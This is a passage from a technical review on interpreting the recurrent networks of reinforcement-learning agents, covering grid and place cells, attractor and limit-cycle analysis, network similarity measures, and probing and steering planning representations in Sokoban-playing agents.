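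Because every ForageWorld arena is new, an analyst could compare a unit's maps across arenas to check whether it encodes position or responds to food or sleep. The field of a unit that helps encode position should stay at the same distance and direction from the start, while the field of a unit that responds to food or sleep should move with the food patches or sleeping places.

Place cells in the hippocampus typically have one or a few firing fields in scattered places. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the whole floor. They come in groups called modules. All cells in a module have the same lattice spacing, which grows by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

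An animal's location cannot be determined from a single grid cell, because the cell fires in many places, but it can be determined from several modules of grid cells with different spacings. In one dimension, if one module repeats every 3 metres and another every 4, the position 7 metres has remainders 1 and 3, and no other whole number of metres from 0 to 11 has that pair. Subtracting the current position's remainders from the goal's also gives the distance to the goal. From 2 metres, where both remainders are 2, to 7 metres, the differences are 2 modulo 3 and 1 modulo 4, and 5 is the only whole number below 12 with those remainders. Many theorists therefore think grid cells help animals head directly for remembered places.

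### Grid-like units that guided an agent

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues tested this idea. They first trained a network, without reward, to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells from the speed and turning of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. An LSTM with 128 units received these inputs and passed its output through a layer of 512 units, from which the network made its predictions. At each training step, the researchers silenced a random half of the 512 units, a technique called dropout that discourages a network from relying on any one unit.

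After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's average position error was 16 centimetres, compared with 91 centimetres before training. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2%) had grid-like firing maps. The researchers repeated the training 100 times and found similar proportions each time. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint.

This network then became part of a navigating agent. The network continued to learn from place-cell targets, now with noisy movement signals and occasional visual input, while a second LSTM learned from reward to choose actions. The second LSTM received the current activity of the 512-unit layer and that layer's activity from when the agent last reached the goal. The agent took shortcuts when doors opened and outperformed an expert human player.

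The best evidence that the agent used this code comes from an experiment in which Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal activity with activity from a random location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it as if the goal were there. This shows that the layer's activity specifies a destination, but the layer also contains units that are not grid-like. To test the grid-like units specifically, the researchers silenced the most grid-like ones in the goal code, which impaired navigation more than silencing units that were not grid-like.

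These experiments show that a reward-trained policy can use a grid-like code. The grid-like units came from supervised training on position, much as the decodable position code in ForageWorld did, so the experiments do not show that reward produces such a code.

### The dispute over path integration

Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like units emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested that claim by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training algorithms and targets. Most learned to track position with an error below 10 centimetres, but few had even one unit that passed the threshold for being grid-like. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids in earlier papers, so it probably overestimated how common grid-like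 units are.

What mattered most was the form in which a network had to report its position. Networks that output plain coordinates did not develop grids. Nor did those whose targets were simple bumps of activity, each centred on one place. Grids appeared with targets in which each bump had a trough around it, roughly a difference of two Gaussians. At distance $r$ from the centre, such a target has the value

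$$f(r) = \alpha_E\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

With suitable widths and heights, most of the variation across a population of these targets consists of waves of one length. A network that has to reproduce the targets tends to build its units from waves of that length, and three such waves crossing at 60 degrees make a triangular lattice. The researcher's choice of the widths $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ therefore sets the spacing of the grid. Real place cells don't have the trough that these targets have. The networks also almost always developed only one grid module, whereas brains have several.

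In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that path-integrating networks develop hexagonal grids when their units can't have negative activity. They reply to the criticism of this work in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), where they maintain that grids appear robustly in the conditions where the theory predicts them and don't appear where it predicts they won't.

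Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that the theory describes the targets, not path integration. Indeed, Sorscher's group had obtained grids in networks that received no movement signal and only had to reproduce the targets. Schaeffer's group also found that the theory did not reliably predict when grids would form. With difference-of-Gaussians targets in the range where it predicts grids, networks developed them only occasionally, and two networks that differed only in their random starting weights could give different results. Simple bump-shaped targets did produce square lattices in new code released by Sorscher's group, but the lattices disappeared when Schaeffer's group reduced dropout or changed the learning rate, and the networks tracked position just as well without them.

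Both sides agree that the targets matter, but Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on whether path integration alone produces grids. It does not, since thousands of networks learned it without them. Path integration may still be part of the explanation. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what grid cells are for, favours combining path integration with pressure to encode position efficiently.

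Grid-like maps are also weak evidence about what a network does. Smooth random noise can produce patterns with some hexagonal symmetry. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group found that the units in Banino and colleagues' network were indistinguishable from such noise. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like units even in non-recurrent networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

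These results suggest that a search for grid-like units in the ForageWorld agent would probably find none. The auxiliary position loss trains the agent's GRU to output plain coordinates, and the sweep by Schaeffer and colleagues covered both GRUs and coordinate targets. The absence of grid-like units would not mean that the agent tracks position badly.

### Place fields in an agent trained on reward

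*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) reports place-like units in an agent trained without position inputs or position targets. The agent explores a virtual maze from a first-person view and earns reward for reaching an invisible goal. The walls and goal stay in the same places across episodes, while the starting point varies.

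Its memory has a fixed design that training does not change. A visual network reduces each image to 16 features, each of which is active only about 2.5% of the time. When a feature becomes active, it starts a wave of activity that passes along its own chain of 71 units, one unit per step:

$$x_{t+1} = S x_t + J u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the feature's activity, $J$ feeds it into the first eight units of the chain, and $S$ moves all existing activity one place along. Activity in unit 30 therefore means the agent saw the feature 23 to 30 steps ago. Reward trains the features and the layers that read the chains and choose actions.

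After training, many units in the chains were active in only one part of the maze. The features themselves responded in a few places, and units further along a chain had broader fields. These fields depend partly on the agent's habitual routes. If it usually takes the same route after passing a landmark, then "20 steps since the landmark" corresponds to a particular place. More varied routes would blur the later fields. Lin and colleagues also point out that activity late in a sequence is informative only if the agent's paths are consistent.

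They compared this memory with an LSTM, whose units had firing maps spread across the maze. That difference can't be attributed to the memory alone, because the LSTM agent they examined received dense visual features rather than sparse ones. Input type also had a large effect on performance. The chain-based agent succeeded in 86% of episodes with sparse input and 71% with dense input, while the LSTM agent succeeded in 56% with sparse input and 93% with dense input. Firing maps from an LSTM trained on sparse input would show whether the type of memory or the type of input produces place fields.

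Lin and colleagues also tested whether the spatial units matter for behaviour. In the first layer after the memory, which has 128 units, they shuffled the outgoing weights of the 32 units with the least spatial information. The agent still reached the goal every time, in an average of 1,065 frames. When they did the same to the 32 units with the most spatial information, success fell by only 4.9%, but the average trip lengthened to 2,794 frames. This seems to contradict the studies that Lindsay reviewed, in which a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its importance. However, Lin and colleagues measured spatial information per step, which rises with a unit's overall activity. Their high-scoring units may have mattered partly because they were more active, and comparing equally active units would test this.

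The result may also not apply to ForageWorld because the maze was fixed. Over hundreds of millions of training frames, an agent can store the layout of a single maze in its weights. When Lin and colleagues moved their agent to a new maze, it needed about 150 million more frames of training, whereas a ForageWorld agent has to learn each new arena within one episode.

### Grid and place fields from one objective

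Until recently, models of grid cells and place cells either built in both or assumed one and produced the other. In *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025), place-like units emerged alongside grid cells, but the model trained its grid cells on simulated grid activity because no existing model had produced the two together.

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, trains a recurrent network to predict a simulated animal's next observation from noisy, partly masked observations and the animal's speed and turning. The network is not trained on position targets, so the main objection to earlier grid-cell models does not apply. It has 2,048 units, half of which receive outside input. In the network shown in detail, 307 units were place-like and 58 were grid-like, and most of the grid-like units were in the half that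 receives no outside input.

Design choices still affected how many grid-like units emerged. The network obeys Dale's law, a biological rule that each neuron either excites or inhibits all the cells it connects to. Removing this constraint reduced the number of grid-like units from 58 to 3. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because ten networks that differed only in their random seed averaged 30 grid-like units with a standard deviation of 19, which puts 58 near the top of the range. The number of place-like units varied much less across these networks, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 5.

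Wang and colleagues also trained networks under 1,000 combinations of noise, memory decay and masking. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of them, but grid-like patterns did not appear when too much of the input was masked. The researchers lowered the score needed to call a unit grid-like from 0.3 to 0.1 for these runs, so the results are better evidence of how the settings affect regular patterns than of how often clear grids form.

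The model learns from simulated paths and never chooses an action or receives a reward, so it is not an agent. A similar prediction loss could replace the position loss in ForageWorld, removing the need for privileged position information. However, the agent would then be trained to predict its surroundings, so it would be harder to call it model-free.

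## Attractors and cycles in the recurrent state

Researchers use dynamical analysis to trace how an agent's hidden state changes over time and to look for structures, such as attractors and cycles, that organise its path. Decoders and firing maps describe only what the state contains at one moment.

The simplest structure is a fixed point, a state that the network's update leaves unchanged. If nearby states move towards it, it is an attractor and can hold a memory, because the network returns to it after small disturbances. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or sheet of neighbouring fixed points. It can hold a smoothly varying quantity, such as head direction, which a ring of activity represents in mice. A limit cycle is a closed loop that nearby paths approach, and suits repetitive actions such as walking.

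### Finding fixed points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, describe a way to find fixed points in a trained network. Running the network until it settles finds only the attractors. To find the others as well, they minimise

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert F(x)\rvert^2$$

where $F(x)$ is the velocity of the network's state at $x$. For a GRU, which updates in discrete steps, the equivalent of $F$ is the new hidden state minus the old one. The minimisation starts from many states along the paths that the network takes while doing its task. A point where $q$ is zero is a fixed point. A minimum slightly above zero is a slow point, where the state moves so little that it may act as a fixed point for the length of a task.

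Close to a fixed point the motion is approximately linear, so the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $F$ describe it. A negative eigenvalue means that disturbances in one direction shrink, and a positive one means that they grow. Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_2$$

The velocity is zero at $(1, \tfrac{1}{2})$, $(-1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$ and $(0, 0)$. At the first two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle, which draws states in along one direction and pushes them out along another. It lies on the boundary between the two attractors, where a tiny change in the state determines which one the system reaches.

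They then trained a 1,000-unit network to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs, which allows eight possible memories. Starting from 600 states, the method found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check whether the network uses saddles to switch memories, the researchers varied the strength of one pulse. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the other memory.

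### When actions change the inputs

The memory network receives no input between pulses, so its fixed points stay in place. Sussillo and Barak also trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, using a constant input to specify the frequency. Each fixed point in that network existed only for its own input value.

An agent's input is rarely constant, partly because its actions change what it observes. An analyst can freeze the observation and find where the hidden state would settle if the agent kept seeing the same scene. But the agent would usually move before the state settled, and the network would have different fixed points for the new scene. In ForageWorld, this method may work best during sleep, because a sleeping agent stays in one place for many steps.

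Schlegel and colleagues list other obstacles to analysing recurrent agents. The recordings must follow sequences that an agent could experience, so the analyst needs behaviour that covers enough of the possible situations. Many existing tools come from language processing and do not connect the environment, the agent's internal state and its behaviour. Some need a known correct answer at each moment, which is hard to specify when many actions might be reasonable. Analysts cannot tell from scores when an agent makes a long-term decision or where its policy will fail. Schlegel and colleagues suggest treating the agent and its environment as one coupled system, as Randall Beer did in 2003 with a simulated agent in a simple catching task.

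Their experiments add a difficulty that is easy to overlook: how a network takes in its last action affects the hidden states an analyst sees. They compared two main designs. An additive network treats the last action $a_{t-1}$ as one more input, while a multiplicative network has a separate weight matrix for each action:

$$h_t = \sigma\left(W[o_t, h_{t-1}] + W_a a_{t-1} + b\right) \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_t = \sigma\left(W_{a_{t-1}}[o_t, h_{t-1}]\right)$$

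In one task, the agent moves around a ring of ten positions, only one of which gives a signal, so it has to count its moves to predict the signal. Multiplicative networks predicted it better than additive networks with about the same number of parameters. The multiplicative networks' hidden states came to cluster by position on the ring, while the additive networks' states were still strongly separated by the last action after 500,000 training steps. The plots of these hidden states show individual training runs, so they don't establish how general the difference is. An analyst who finds clusters in a forager's hidden states should check whether they merely reflect the last action.

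The importance of the action input depends on the task. In a T-shaped maze where the agent has to turn to see the walls, networks without this input failed to learn, and the multiplicative design did best. In a version without turning, the networks' median performance was similar with or without the action input. ForageWorld is closer to the second case, because its view never rotates and usually shifts when the agent moves.

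### Loops in agents that repeat a task

Li and colleagues adopt the coupled view. They combine the environment's state $s_t$ and the agent's hidden state $h_t$ into one joint state, $x_t = (s_t, h_t)$, and study how it evolves as the agent acts.

Li and colleagues' agents solve the same maze or game level several times in a row. When an agent reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts. The mazes have 10 × 10 cells, each blocked with a probability of 30%, and the agent sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it. The games come from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels. The policies use simple recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba. Some were trained with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and then shift the weights towards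 the changes that score best.

In new mazes and levels, the agents first explored and then settled into a repeated route. Their hidden states then also traced a closed loop on each attempt. The environment returns the agent to the start, but nothing resets the hidden state, so the hidden state's return is more informative than the position's. The loops appeared with all three types of network and both training methods.

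Loops that passed a test for convergence also closed in the full state space, where the distance between a loop's beginning and end was about $10^{-5}$. Their closed shape in two-dimensional plots is therefore not an artefact of the projection. The measurement covers only these loops, so it doesn't show how often loops form.

### Do small disturbances fade?

A limit cycle also has to attract nearby states. Li and colleagues test this with a finite-time Lyapunov indicator. They run two copies of an episode, disturb one slightly, and measure the separation $\delta$ between their joint states at each step. The indicator is the average logarithmic growth of the separation over $K$ steps:

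$$\lambda(t, K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\log\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}}$$

Suppose the copies start 0.010 apart and are 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002 apart after the next three steps. The logarithms of the three ratios between successive separations are 0.182, −0.693 and −1.099, which add up to −1.609. Dividing by 3 gives an indicator of −0.536, so the separation shrinks on average to $e^{-0.536}$, or 59%, of its value at each step, even though it grew on the first. A positive indicator would mean that the copies drift apart.

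Li and colleagues' published formula divides the $K$ terms by $K - 1$ rather than $K$, which would give −0.805 here. They used $K = 1{,}000$, so the difference changes their values by only 0.1% and cannot change a sign.

The intermediate separations cancel out of the sum, so only the first and last affect the result. This makes the indicator's sign more informative than its size. If a disturbance shrinks from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$ within 50 steps and then stays there because of rounding error, the indicator over 1,000 steps is −0.012, the same as if the disturbance had shrunk steadily throughout.

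The indicator was mostly negative for trained policies in mazes and in Jumper, a Procgen platform game, and positive for networks with random weights. Training therefore produced policies that recover from small disturbances. The random networks are a weak comparison, however, because whether disturbances grow in them depends heavily on the scale of their weights, and a random policy does not settle into a repeated route. Testing policies from partway through training would show whether contraction (the shrinking of disturbances) develops along with skill.

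Li and colleagues also added larger random disturbances to the hidden state. In the mazes and many of the games, the state soon returned to its loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games where the agent has to keep reacting to moving enemies or fish. A ForageWorld agent, surrounded by wandering cows and predators, may have more in common with the agents in these two games than with the maze agents.

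### Rhythm from outside and inside

Li and colleagues explain the loops as the response of a contracting network to a repeating input. Suppose each step shrinks the distance between any two hidden states to at most a fraction $c$ of its previous value, and the observations repeat every $T$ steps. After one repetition, the distance is at most $c^T$ times its original value. With $c = 0.9$ and $T = 20$, at most 12% of a disturbance remains after one repetition and at most 1.5% after two. All states in the region therefore converge on a single path that repeats every $T$ steps.

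By this argument, any contracting network would show loops when it receives repeating observations. The agent's loops are more interesting because the agent must also choose the actions that bring about those observations. To test whether the loops led to the right actions, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one repetition and replayed them to 100,000 copies of the network started from random hidden states. Most copies settled into "ghost orbits", loops in which the network would have chosen the wrong actions. Only a few clusters of loops produced the actions needed to keep the cycle going.

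The ghost orbits also show that contraction is only local. The loop a copy reached depended on where it started, whereas all 100,000 copies would have ended up in the same loop if every pair of states converged. This dependence is useful in an agent because it lets the hidden state preserve information about the past.

### Loops and routes

Li and colleagues next asked whether agents with similar routes have similar loops. They turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance from it, then used the distance between two images to measure how much the routes differ. In an artificial example, a small detour gave a distance of 2.32 from the original route and a large one gave 4.67. They represented each loop by its centroid, the average of its hidden states.

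Over many pairs, the distance between routes correlated closely with the distance between centroids:

| Task and network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Maze, Mamba | 0.95 |
| Jumper, Mamba | 0.85 |
| Jumper, GRU | 0.75 |

The results show that similar routes have loops in similar places. Li and colleagues describe this as a link between behaviour and the geometry of the loops, but a centroid gives only a loop's position, and loops of very different size or shape can have the same centroid.

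They also used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combination of hidden-state variables and the combination of route-image variables that correlate most strongly, then looks for further pairs. The first ten correlations all exceeded 0.7. As a control, they generated random states that would lead to the same actions. With these states, the correlations fell sharply after the third, so the actions alone do not explain the match between hidden states and route images. But the random states did not depend on what the agent observed, and similar routes may produce similar observations, which could also explain the match. An untrained recurrent network that receives the agent's observations would be a better control, as in the bandit experiments of Mikulik and colleagues.

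An intervention in the maze gives stronger evidence that the agents use this information. Agents typically needed about 250 steps to settle on their best route, but only about 50 when Li and colleagues started them with a hidden state from a settled loop. They still needed only about 50 steps when the researchers kept just the dimensions most correlated with the route and randomised the rest. When the researchers randomised only the route-correlated dimensions, the agents again needed about 250 steps.

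These dimensions therefore contain the information the agent needs to follow the route. The experiment does not show that the cycle itself matters, because a fixed memory such as "the goal is in the upper right" could shorten the search just as much.

### From repeated mazes to new arenas

The maze agents meet the same walls and goal on every attempt, so their observations repeat in a regular pattern. A ForageWorld agent gets a new arena after each death, and nothing resets it to a fixed start while it is alive. Li and colleagues did not test tasks without repeated episodes, but they suggest that fixed points or chaotic paths might organise behaviour in such tasks. Whether ForageWorld agents have limit cycles is an open question.

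The hidden state may still trace rough loops, because daylight comes and goes, hunger and thirst build up between meals, and agents move back and forth between patches they know. Researchers would learn little about foraging from a loop that follows daylight. They could compare hidden states on successive visits to the same patch, at similar levels of light and hunger, and then repeat the test with constant light.

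A forager's need to remember also limits how strongly its network can contract. In the maze, the agent sees the same surroundings on every attempt, which refreshes its memory. A forager may need to remember a patch it last saw 500 steps ago. If all differences between hidden states shrank by 1% per step, only 0.7% of the difference between "food to the north" and "food to the south" would remain after 500 steps. To keep the memory, the network would need some directions in which differences persist, as in a continuous attractor, or separate attractors for different memories.

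Researchers could measure this by running two copies of the agent in the same arena with the same random numbers and disturbing the hidden state of one. If both copies receive the observations recorded from the undisturbed agent, the indicator shows whether the disturbance fades within the network itself. If each copy acts for itself, one different step can lead it to a different cow or predator, and the hidden states may diverge even when they converge under identical observations. The difference between the two results would show how much the agent's actions amplify small changes.

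### Comparing one network with another

Two agents can solve a task with different units and different numbers of them, so researchers need measures that do not match units one by one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between one network's states with the distances between another's. Suppose that the distances between a network's states in three situations are 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding distances in another network are 2, 4 and 6. The two sets of distances correlate perfectly, so RSA treats the networks as alike. RSA can also compare a network with a brain. Li and colleagues' comparison of routes and centroids is also a form of RSA, with distances between routes in place of a second network's distances.

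RSA ignores the order in which states occur. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to compare how states change over time. It works in three steps:

1. Combine each recorded state with the states just before it.
2. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next combined state from the present one.
3. Find the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two matrices, $A_x$ and $A_y$, as similar as possible.

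The remaining difference is the distance between the networks:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert$$

One test of DSA used 240 small networks trained on the three-pulse memory task. All had the same arrangement of eight attractors, but the shapes of their paths differed. A measure based on shape grouped the networks by architecture, while DSA measured almost no difference between them. DSA also distinguished networks that make decisions in different ways, even when inputs were chosen to make their average paths nearly identical.

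Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that neither a small nor a large DSA distance supports a clear conclusion. They count two systems as equivalent if relabelling the states of one produces the other. Some relabellings stretch or shear the space, which no rotation can do. These two matrices are a simple example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

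The two matrices describe the same system in different coordinates, with one direction shrinking to 90% per step and another to 50%. But the DSA distance between them cannot be zero, because a rotation leaves the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged and the sums here are 1.06 and 1.22. The opposite error can also occur. A rotation may align two matrices without corresponding to any relabelling of states, which makes different systems look alike. Ostrow and colleagues note that one can search over all invertible matrices instead of rotations. That would solve the problem in the example but allow even more false matches.

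Godara and colleagues propose searching only over matrices that come from a relabelling. In their tests on a one-variable equation, the method recognised equivalent systems that DSA missed. But they had given the method a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and nobody would know such a family in advance for two 512-unit foragers.

*InputDSA* points out that DSA ignores inputs, so it may classify two similar systems as different because they receive different inputs. This is a further problem for comparing agents, because two foragers that walk different paths receive different observations even if their networks are identical. Playing the same recorded observations to both networks would remove that difference, but at least one of them would then receive observations that do not follow from its own actions.

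### Conclusions that depend on the measure

The choice of similarity measure can decide the result. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) report this finding in *Conclusions about neural network to brain alignment are profoundly impacted by the similarity measure*, which *ReSi* (2024) cites in a benchmark of similarity measures. They posted a revised version in July 2026, and the new title listed in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) keeps the conclusion.

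*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same problem for recurrent networks. The study compared task-trained networks with recordings from monkeys, and the networks that scored as most like the brain differed from one measure to another. It also adjusted artificial data directly to raise each score. High scores did not guarantee that the data encoded the task as the brain recordings did, and no single threshold for a good score applied across measures and datasets.

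Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Alex Williams contrasts regression scores with geometric ones. A high regression score means that one system contains the information needed to predict the other, but the reverse may not be true. A high score on a geometric measure such as RSA means that both systems organise information in the same way. Williams recommends reporting several measures, but warns that some popular ones are almost the same. For instance, RSA becomes equivalent to centered kernel alignment after a small adjustment, so agreement between those two is not independent support.

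Researchers can use foraging agents' behaviour to choose between similarity measures. If a measure rates two agents as similar, they should respond similarly when a wall blocks a familiar route or a patch runs out of food. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) describes it as an open question which measures reliably capture such differences in behaviour. Researchers could study this question in ForageWorld by training many agents, giving them the same behavioural tests, and checking which measure best predicts how their responses differ.

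## Testing whether decoded plans cause behaviour

A decoder can show that an agent's hidden state contains information about where the agent will go, but not that the agent uses that information. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge predicts how far the car will travel, but moving the needle by hand does not change the distance. To find out whether a decoded plan causes behaviour, researchers have to change the plan and watch what the agent does.

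The definition of planning given earlier requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and be influenced by them when it acts. Bush and colleagues gathered separate evidence for each condition in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban.

### Probing a Sokoban agent for plans

The board has 8 × 8 squares, four boxes and four targets, and the agent sees the whole board. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. Looking ahead therefore helps more than in a game where players can undo their mistakes.

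The agent is a DRC, the recurrent design mentioned earlier that behaves as though it plans. It has three recurrent layers, each an LSTM whose memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square's numbers using the current numbers for that square and its neighbours. Before each move, it runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

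Bush and colleagues guessed that such an agent might plan by storing two facts about each square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). A linear probe predicts a fact's value for one square from that square's 32 numbers. The probe has only 160 weights, so it could hardly solve the puzzle itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the observation.

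No box will ever leave about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each value, let $P$ be the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and $R$ the share of its true cases that the probe finds. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average over the five values. A probe that always answered "never" for boxes would score about 0.19. Averaging the published scores for each value gives these results, with the best layer shown for the cell state:

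| Probe input | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Observation, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Cell state, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Cell state, 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the observation probe receives at most nine squares, while the network's memory of a single square already combines information from across the board. The gap between the probes shows that the network has computed something about routes that is not present in the local scene. It could still have done this with a large stock of learned rules, without evaluating any alternatives.

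The researchers also tried to decode the agent's actions one to ten steps ahead from a layer's whole cell state, but this worked only slightly better than decoding them from the whole observation. The agent seems to store its plan as routes on the board rather than as an ordered list of moves, so an analyst who looked only for such a list would have found little sign of a plan.

### Plans that form and change

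Reading the probe at every square produces a map of arrows. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they met. Often several routes grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, which is efficient because two short searches usually explore fewer squares than one long one.

Some of the changes look like evaluation. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced it. In other levels, the network first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during an episode, the network found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the old route. The researchers suggest that the network may stop searching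 once it has a complete route.

These are selected examples from hand-designed levels, but two measurements support them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. They also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this from a search that advances a few squares per tick.

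### Steering the agent with its own plan

To test the third condition, the researchers edited the cell state. A probe has a weight vector $w_k$ for each value $k$, and adding it to the memory $g$ of a square makes that square look more like a case of $k$:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used vectors from probes with random weights, scaled to a similar length.

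| Layer edited | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often on walking routes, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short path can divert the agent. Their success rates also varied widely. In layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, which implies that at least one succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. The box result in the same layer is much clearer, at 80.6% against 4.1% for random vectors.

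These edits made the agent choose a worse route than usual. The agent fails a further 200 levels unless it has time to wait. In this set, edits that pointed it towards the right first moves let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, which damage to the network would be unlikely to do. In layer 2, vectors for the agent's own steps were highly successful, but vectors for the box's direction did no better than random ones.

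### Other networks and Mini Pacman

The DRC's repeated ticks and board-shaped memory might make it a special case, so Bush and colleagues repeated the main tests on three other networks. Two were DRCs, one with a single layer and nine ticks per move, the other with nine layers and one tick. The third was a ResNet, a feedforward network with 24 blocks and no memory. They could decode plans from all three networks and steer the networks with edits.

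The layers where probes decoded a plan most accurately were not always the best layers for editing it. In the nine-layer DRC, probes decoded box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to those routes worked much better at layer 6. In the ResNet, edits were very successful at the first block, although probes were more accurate in later blocks. These results are direct evidence that a probe's accuracy does not measure how much a network relies on the information the probe decodes.

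Mini Pacman is closer to foraging. The agent eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it, although it still sees the whole maze. Probes for the agent's next step onto each square had little success. After trying several targets, the researchers could decode which squares the agent would visit within 16 steps. The decoded paths often led towards a power pill or an edible ghost, and the agent seemed to revise its routes more than the Sokoban agent did. The researchers call these results very preliminary. They report no edits in this game, so the third condition remains untested there.

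### A planning algorithm in the weights

Probes and edits do not show how a network builds its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this process for another DRC trained on Sokoban.

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers viewed across the whole board, so the network has 96 channels, of which 59 represent paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can therefore read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

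To test whether these path channels matter, the researchers erased the channels' stored values at each step and let the network recompute them from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

They then changed channel values to make the agent take a different action, and measured how often this worked over 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on box probes. For the agent's own path, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one, because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The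 results for the agent-path probes support this conclusion, but it is too strong for the box probes, which steered the agent almost as reliably as the channels did. Edits to channels that hold the immediate next action worked nearly every time, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels feed the output directly.

The weights between path channels effectively encode part of a transition model, which describes how each move changes the world. If the "box right" channel is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would land. Other weights extend a route backwards from a target or turn it in a new direction. The network produces negative values at walls and other obstacles, which stop routes from extending into them. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, erasing it and leaving room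 for another. Where two routes compete for a square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

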